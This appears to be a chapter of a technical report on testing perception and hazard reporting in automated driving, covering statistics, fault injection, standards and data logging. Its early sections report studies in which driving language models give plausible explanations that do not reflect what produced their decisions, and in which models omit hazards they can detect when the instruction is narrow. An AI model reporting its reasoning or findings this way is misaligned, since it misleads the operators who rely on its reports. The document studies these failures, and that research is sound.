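An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the decision, and only plausible if it just sounds right to a reader. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a test of faithfulness for driving models that write out their reasoning before choosing a path. The test replaces the stated reason with filler, reverses it, or substitutes one from another scene. If the path stays the same, the model did not depend on that reason.

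*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which researchers gave driving models contradictory reasons to brake hard, turn or accelerate in the same scene. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either the camera images or a record of the car's recent motion. One model, AlpaMayo-1.5, showed no measurable influence from the text in any condition. A sensible explanation is therefore poor evidence of how the model chose its path. The models' own explanations aren't necessarily false, because the images could lead to both an accurate description and a suitable path.

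Some explanations have no basis in the scene. Gangisetty (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, found that models sometimes gave confident driving advice when they received no image. A model can also choose the right action for the wrong reason. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly chose to turn right but gave "no lane on the right" as its reason. A test that scored only the action would count this as a success.

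Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network most, have similar problems. According to *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025), earlier studies found that many heat maps did not change when researchers randomised the network's weights. Such a map can't reflect what the network has learned. Other heat maps highlighted road edges that the driving software never used. The paper proposes having the model produce its action and explanation together, but the *CausalDriveBench* results suggest that this does not guarantee a connection between them.

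Changing the input is a more direct test. *What Do They See?* (2026) edits objects out of camera images and measures how the planned path changes. If a car still brakes after the researchers remove a pedestrian from the image, the pedestrian was probably not the reason.

The same test works on the example car's log. Without the radar report, the chance that the object is real would have been 4%, and the car would only have eased off. A faithful explanation of the hard braking must therefore mention the radar. The camera result belongs in the full report, but the car would have braked hard without it.

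### Hazards outside the assigned task

An explanation can be accurate and still leave out the most important hazard. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four language models 36 written driving scenes, each with a vehicle ahead and a separate hazard, such as a child entering the road.

| Instruction | Share of answers that mentioned the hazard |
|---|---|
| Report all hazards | About 100% |
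| Report the status of the vehicle ahead | 58% to 97%, depending on the model |
| Report only the vehicle ahead and nothing else | 8% to 33% |

The models could identify the hazards, since they reported nearly all of them when the instruction was open, but they often left hazards out when it was narrow. The strict version is an extreme case because it explicitly forbids mentioning anything else. The second instruction, however, is much like one a developer might write.

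The effect was stronger in 64 radiology scenarios, where the unrequested findings were less obvious. GPT-4o mentioned a second, life-threatening finding in only 8% of cases when asked for a detailed assessment of a lung nodule. Among newer models, GPT-5 omitted every such finding in its usable answers, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported most of them.

Shin's remedy is to give a second model the same input and an open question. In 24 radiology scenarios, the second model restored every finding that the first had omitted. It also raised a false alert in three of 24 scenarios with nothing to add. Shin did not test this method on driving. In a car, a second model could similarly check for dangers other than the vehicle that the first model is tracking, but the extra query would take time, and false alerts could cause needless braking.

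### How people respond to alerts

Even a correct alert helps only if the person can use it in time. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on automated inland vessels in which a person could need more than 20 s to take control, even in simple situations. Surveys of crews on conventional merchant ships suggest that understanding a situation and responding to it can take minutes. In another study they cite, operators performed worse when supervising three vessels than when supervising one, and how well they took over depended on whether they had 20 s or 60 s to respond.

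The boat runs also gave some indication of what operators want from an alert. They preferred short phrases to dense text and needed a constant, obvious display of who was in control. Switching between the map and the camera view divided their attention, so they asked for the hazard's label, distance and direction to appear in the camera picture. They also wanted to know when the system had last detected the hazard, so they would not waste time searching for it. These findings come from five runs of a single scenario, so they can suggest a design but do not prove that it works.

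A persuasive but wrong alert can be worse than none. Shin cites an experiment in which physicians interpreting chest X-rays performed about 40% worse with inaccurate advice than with accurate advice, whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a colleague. A remote operator who reads "lane clear" might be misled in the same way, so the alert should include the marked picture as well as the conclusion. The picture would help the operator catch a false statement about the marked place, but it would help less with an omission. If the alert omits a second piece of debris, the operator has little reason to look for it, and people tend to check automated systems less closely once they trust them.

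## Testing whether the procedure is good enough

A developer has to show that the whole procedure, from the first anomaly score to the alert, makes few enough mistakes to be used on public roads. Four measures describe how it performs in operation.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| False alarms per hour | Separate needless alarms, divided by driving time |
| Misses per hazard | Hazards that the system did not report in time, divided by all hazards the car met |
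| Detection delay | Time from the moment a sensor could first detect the hazard to the confirmed report |
| Correct attribution | Faults for which the system named the right cause, divided by all faults |

Even at a false-alarm rate of one in a million frames, a car that processes ten frames a second would have a false alarm about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have 360 false alarms a day, and a fleet of 4,000 would have 1,440. If one in 1,000 of those alarms led to a rear-end collision, the larger fleet would have about ten collisions a week.

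### Why benchmark figures are not enough

Tests of anomaly detectors usually report AUROC and FPR95. Suppose a detector gives each frame a score, and the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for normal frames and on 3.29 for frames with a hazard. Its AUROC is 99% and its FPR95 is 5%, which look like good results. But at ten frames a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means 1,800 false alarms an hour. To reduce the rate to one in a million frames, the developer must raise the threshold from 1.65 to 4.75, and the detector then misses 93% of the frames with a hazard.

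AUROC hides this problem because it summarizes performance across every threshold, including many that no car could use. FPR95 describes a single threshold, which is far too low in this example. A conformal threshold would control false alarms but give no information about misses.

Benchmarks also tend to count pixels, points or frames instead of hazards. If a picture contains a 20,000-pixel lorry and the 168-pixel strip of tyre, a detector that finds only the lorry catches 99% of the anomalous pixels but misses half the hazards. Counting frames can also hide missed hazards. Suppose 100 hazards are each in view for 30 frames, and the detector finds them in 95% of those frames. It may have lost every hazard for a frame or two, which does little harm, or it may have missed five hazards completely.

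A test of detection delay has to account for distance. Vassilev and colleagues judge detectors by whether a car could still stop at a stop sign. They average the confidence of five detection models and check whether the average exceeds a set threshold while the car is still farther from the sign than its stopping distance. At 48 km/h with a one-second reaction, that distance is 26 m on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet asphalt. Models that first recognised every sign at 40 m would pass on the dry road but fail on the wet one, even though they missed no signs.

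### How many trials a claim needs

A system that has met 300 hazards without a miss may still have a miss rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p with 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the system misses none of 300 hazards, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 1%. If it misses none of 3,000, the limit is 0.1%, and if it misses one, the limit is about 0.16%. The same rule works for driving time. To support a claim of at most one false alarm in 28 hours, the car must drive 84 hours without one.

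Testing for misses takes much longer because hazards are rare. Suppose a developer wants to claim that its system misses at most one hazard in 10,000, and a car meets debris in its lane once every 100 hours. The test needs 30,000 hazards, or three million hours of driving, which would take 1,000 cars 300 days at ten hours a day.

The system also has to be much better than claimed to have a good chance of passing. A system with a true miss rate of exactly one in 10,000 would get through the 30,000 hazards without a miss only 5% of the time, while one with a rate of one in 100,000 would do so 74% of the time. A software update during the test changes the system, so strictly the count has to start again.

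### Replayed and simulated scenes

Developers can shorten this work by replaying recordings or generating scenes in a simulator. But the 3/n limit assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the hazards the car will meet, and artificial test sets often violate both assumptions.

Suppose a developer makes 3,000 scenes by varying the light and weather in 30 recordings, with 100 versions of each. If the system's success depends only on the original recording, there are really 30 trials, and the limit is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Even a weak dependence matters. With m versions of each recording and a correlation of ρ between their results, n scenes are worth about

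n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of 0.1 reduces the 3,000 scenes to about 275 and raises the limit to 1.1%.

Simulating more scenes cannot show whether the system detects a hazard that the simulator never produces. If such hazards make up 2% of those on real roads and the system misses all of them, its true miss rate is at least 2%, even if it detects every hazard in a million simulated trials. Vassilev and colleagues drew their results mainly from simulation and used data from a test vehicle as a qualitative check.

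Recordings contain real sensor data, but they don't change in response to what the car does. If the new software brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded images no longer match where the car would be. And once developers have tuned the software on a scene, passing that scene is no longer evidence of how the software will handle a new one.

### Injecting sensor faults

Sensor faults are also too rare to wait for, so testers use fault injection, in which they corrupt a sensor or its data and observe how the system responds. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) did this with Baidu's Apollo software, which combines camera and lidar data. Their method, FADE, simulates 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults.

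FADE runs each traffic scene with and without the fault. It attributes a violation to the fault only if the car had none in the fault-free run. Violations include collisions, obstructing other road users, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination. A genetic algorithm then adjusts the fault's details, such as its severity, and keeps the versions that most reduce the estimated time to a collision or push the car farthest from its normal path.

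The team tested each fault in 100 scenes and repeated the experiment ten times. The table gives average results for a selection of faults.

| Fault | Sensor | Violations per 100 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong angle after a bumpy road | Lidar | 95.0 |
| Electromagnetic interference | Lidar | 87.4 |
| Pulses from other lidars | Lidar | 78.6 |
| Loss of beams through ageing | Lidar | 60.8 |
| Broken lens | Camera | 34.2 |
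| Overexposure | Camera | 28.1 |
| Snow on the lens | Camera | 22.6 |
| Raindrops on the lens | Camera | 10.2 |
| Dust on the lens | Camera | 1.8 |
| Wrong angle after a bumpy road | Camera | 0.6 |

Apollo coped with a misaligned camera because the lidar still supplied correct distances, but a misaligned lidar put objects in the wrong place and the camera could not correct the error. Some camera faults mattered only in particular situations. For example, a reddish tint made the software read a green traffic light as red, and a yellowish tint made it read a yellow light as green. Strong light caused many more violations when it affected both sensors at once, an example of a common-cause failure.

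FADE searches for harmful versions of each fault, and randomly chosen versions caused fewer violations, so the figures don't measure the chance of a crash if a real lidar slips out of position. The count also gives a failure to reach the destination the same weight as a collision.

Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce some of the violations with a real vehicle. They covered parts of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, moved or tilted the lidar, and shone a powerful torch at the sensors. They used cardboard boxes to represent other road users. The violation recurred in an average of 60% of cases with a covered lens, 82% with a tilted lidar and 92% with strong light on both sensors.

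These results suggest that many of the simulated failures are realistic. They are not evidence that the simulated successes are realistic, because the team selected only cases that had failed. A 3/n limit from simulation depends on those successes being realistic.

### Scoring the diagnosis

A tester who injects a fault knows the true cause and can check whether a diagnosis is right. *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called IRCA on Autoware. After a failure, IRCA replaces a suspected module's output with the correct output and reruns the scene. If the failure disappears, that module was part of the cause. IRCA repeats this with different modules and combinations until it identifies the chain that led to the failure.

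| Faults | Faulty modules found | Accused modules that were faulty | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ones from Autoware's public bug reports | 95.1% | 95.8% | 4.7 min |
| One injected fault | 97.5% | 96.1% | 1.6 min |
| Several injected faults | 89.8% | 87.7% | 3.9 min |

An earlier method, AID, assumes a single root cause. It found 91.3% of the faulty modules when there was one fault, but only 47.7% when there were several. A developer who tested only single faults would have missed this weakness.

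The 95.1% for real faults is somewhat generous because a failure could have several chains of causes, and Wang and colleagues compared IRCA's answer with whichever chain it matched best. For the version of Autoware that combines camera and lidar, this gave an F1 score of 97.5%. When IRCA had to find the modules in every chain, the score fell to 78.3%.

All the real faults in this test also led to missed objects, so the result is weak evidence about ghosts. IRCA's F1 score was 96.6% when the team injected missing objects into two modules at once, but 77.6% when it injected ghosts into the same two modules.

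IRCA takes minutes and requires the correct outputs, so it is a tool for engineers and cannot replace a live monitor like the one by Antonante and colleagues. It can find faults that are hard to spot in a single module. In one simulated drive, the car stopped in front of a ramp as if it were an obstacle. IRCA ruled out the object-recognition modules, and further analysis showed that the planner was also receiving unfiltered lidar points. Autoware's developers confirmed the problem.

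### What the industry standards require

Four standards cover different parts of the evidence.

| Standard | Main requirements for perception and its monitoring |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Detect dangerous hardware and software faults and reach a safe state within a set time. It recommends fault injection as one way to test this |
| ISO 21448 | Look for conditions, such as dark debris on dark asphalt, that cause errors in a system without faults. Show that the remaining risk is acceptable and keep monitoring it in the field |
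| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set safety requirements for AI models and their training data, and check after release that they still hold |
| UL 4600 | Present a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, and track indicators that could prove its assumptions wrong |

None of the four sets a general limit on false alarms per hour or misses per hazard, so the developer has to choose and justify the limits.

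### The UN regulation on automated driving

The UN's new rules take a similar approach. A UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries adopted identical rules in two votes because they belong to two separate agreements on vehicle regulation.

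The 1958 agreement lets manufacturers sell an automated vehicle produced in one member country in any other without further checks. The version for these countries, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the regulation on 30 July, and it will take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object.

The United States, Canada and China are not party to the 1958 agreement and voted under the 1998 agreement instead. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start its own process for bringing the rules into national law. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the January draft, the law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not do so. China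 has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

The draft that Sidley describes requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, submit a safety case, monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events. The driving system must "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" its task, but the draft has no numerical limits. Cars with very different rates of misses and false alarms could therefore meet the wording, and the authorities would have to judge the evidence in the safety case.

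The reporting rules may also leave gaps. SAE, an engineering standards body, notes in its comment on the draft, *ADS* (2026), that manufacturers don't have to report a completed safety stop solely because the vehicle chose an unsafe place. Some of the robotaxi stops that obstructed traffic or emergency crews might therefore never appear in the reports.

### Which data to keep

SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) points out that an automated car may be the only source of information about its own crash. The UN rules therefore require a data recorder. It stores time-stamped events, such as the start of automated driving, and saves more detailed data when something serious happens. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* gives a collision and a fallback started by the system as examples.

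The working group on recorders agreed in April 2026 to require images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026), a conference summary from June, describes the image resolution as undecided and the visual record as likely to consist mainly of camera images.

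Such a record could be misleading in the running example, because only the lidar and radar detected the object. Halving the image resolution would shrink the strip of tyre from 28 by 6 pixels to 14 by 3, so an investigator might conclude that the car had braked for nothing. If nobody hit the car and it kept driving itself, the braking might not trigger a detailed recording.

For a later diagnosis, the developer should keep more than the minimum:

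- raw data from every sensor that covered the area, including those that detected nothing;
- detections that the software rejected, with their scores and the thresholds at the time;
- the time at which each sensor took a measurement and the time at which the software received it;
- calibration values, health checks and software versions.

The record must also distinguish a broken sensor from one that detected nothing. The European rules for crash recorders, published on EUR-Lex, require the recorder to note when a sensor was not operating because it had failed.

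Storing all the sensor data is impractical. An uncompressed colour camera recording 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at 30 frames a second produces about 187 MB a second. A lidar recording 100,000 points per sweep, at 16 bytes per point and 10 sweeps a second, adds 16 MB a second. Together they would fill about 730 GB an hour, but a 14-second clip takes about 2.8 GB. The car can keep the latest data in a temporary buffer and save a clip when needed.

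A miss raises no alarm, so a car that saves clips only after alarms will keep its false alarms but not its misses. It should also save data when sensors disagree, when a driver intervenes and when it detects an object unusually late. If the camera first reports the strip of tyre at 30 m, for example, engineers can search the earlier frames to find out why it missed the strip at 60 m. A small random sample of ordinary driving can reveal common errors that none of these triggers catches, but it will rarely include an object as uncommon as a strip of tyre.

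### Returning field reports to training

Field reports help only if engineers can find the relevant cases. Poor labels can hide those cases, and NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling caused crashes to go unreported. Using the current model to label new recordings can also hide cases, because a model that missed the tyre will label the road as empty. People should check the recordings in which sensors disagreed, and leave an object labelled "unknown" if they can't identify it.

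An average can hide failures on rare cases even when the labels are correct. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 hazards, of which 20 are strips of tyre. A model that misses all 20 loses only 0.2 percentage points of overall recall. The developer should therefore report results for each type of hazard separately, along with the number of examples. Even if a model detected all 20 strips, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

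Developers often repeat rare examples during training so that the model learns them, but this can distort its probabilities. If debris appears in one training frame in ten but only one real frame in 10,000, the training data exaggerate the odds of debris by a factor of about 1,100. A model's estimate of a 90% chance of debris should then fall to 0.8% after correcting for the real frequency. Without the correction, repeating examples to reduce misses could produce many false alarms.

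Finally, the developer should divide recordings between training and testing by incident, not by frame. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a model trained on one frame of a tyre will probably recognise the tyre in the next. The retraining test by Aslam and colleagues had this weakness. Recordings used for training can still show whether a later update brings the old error back.
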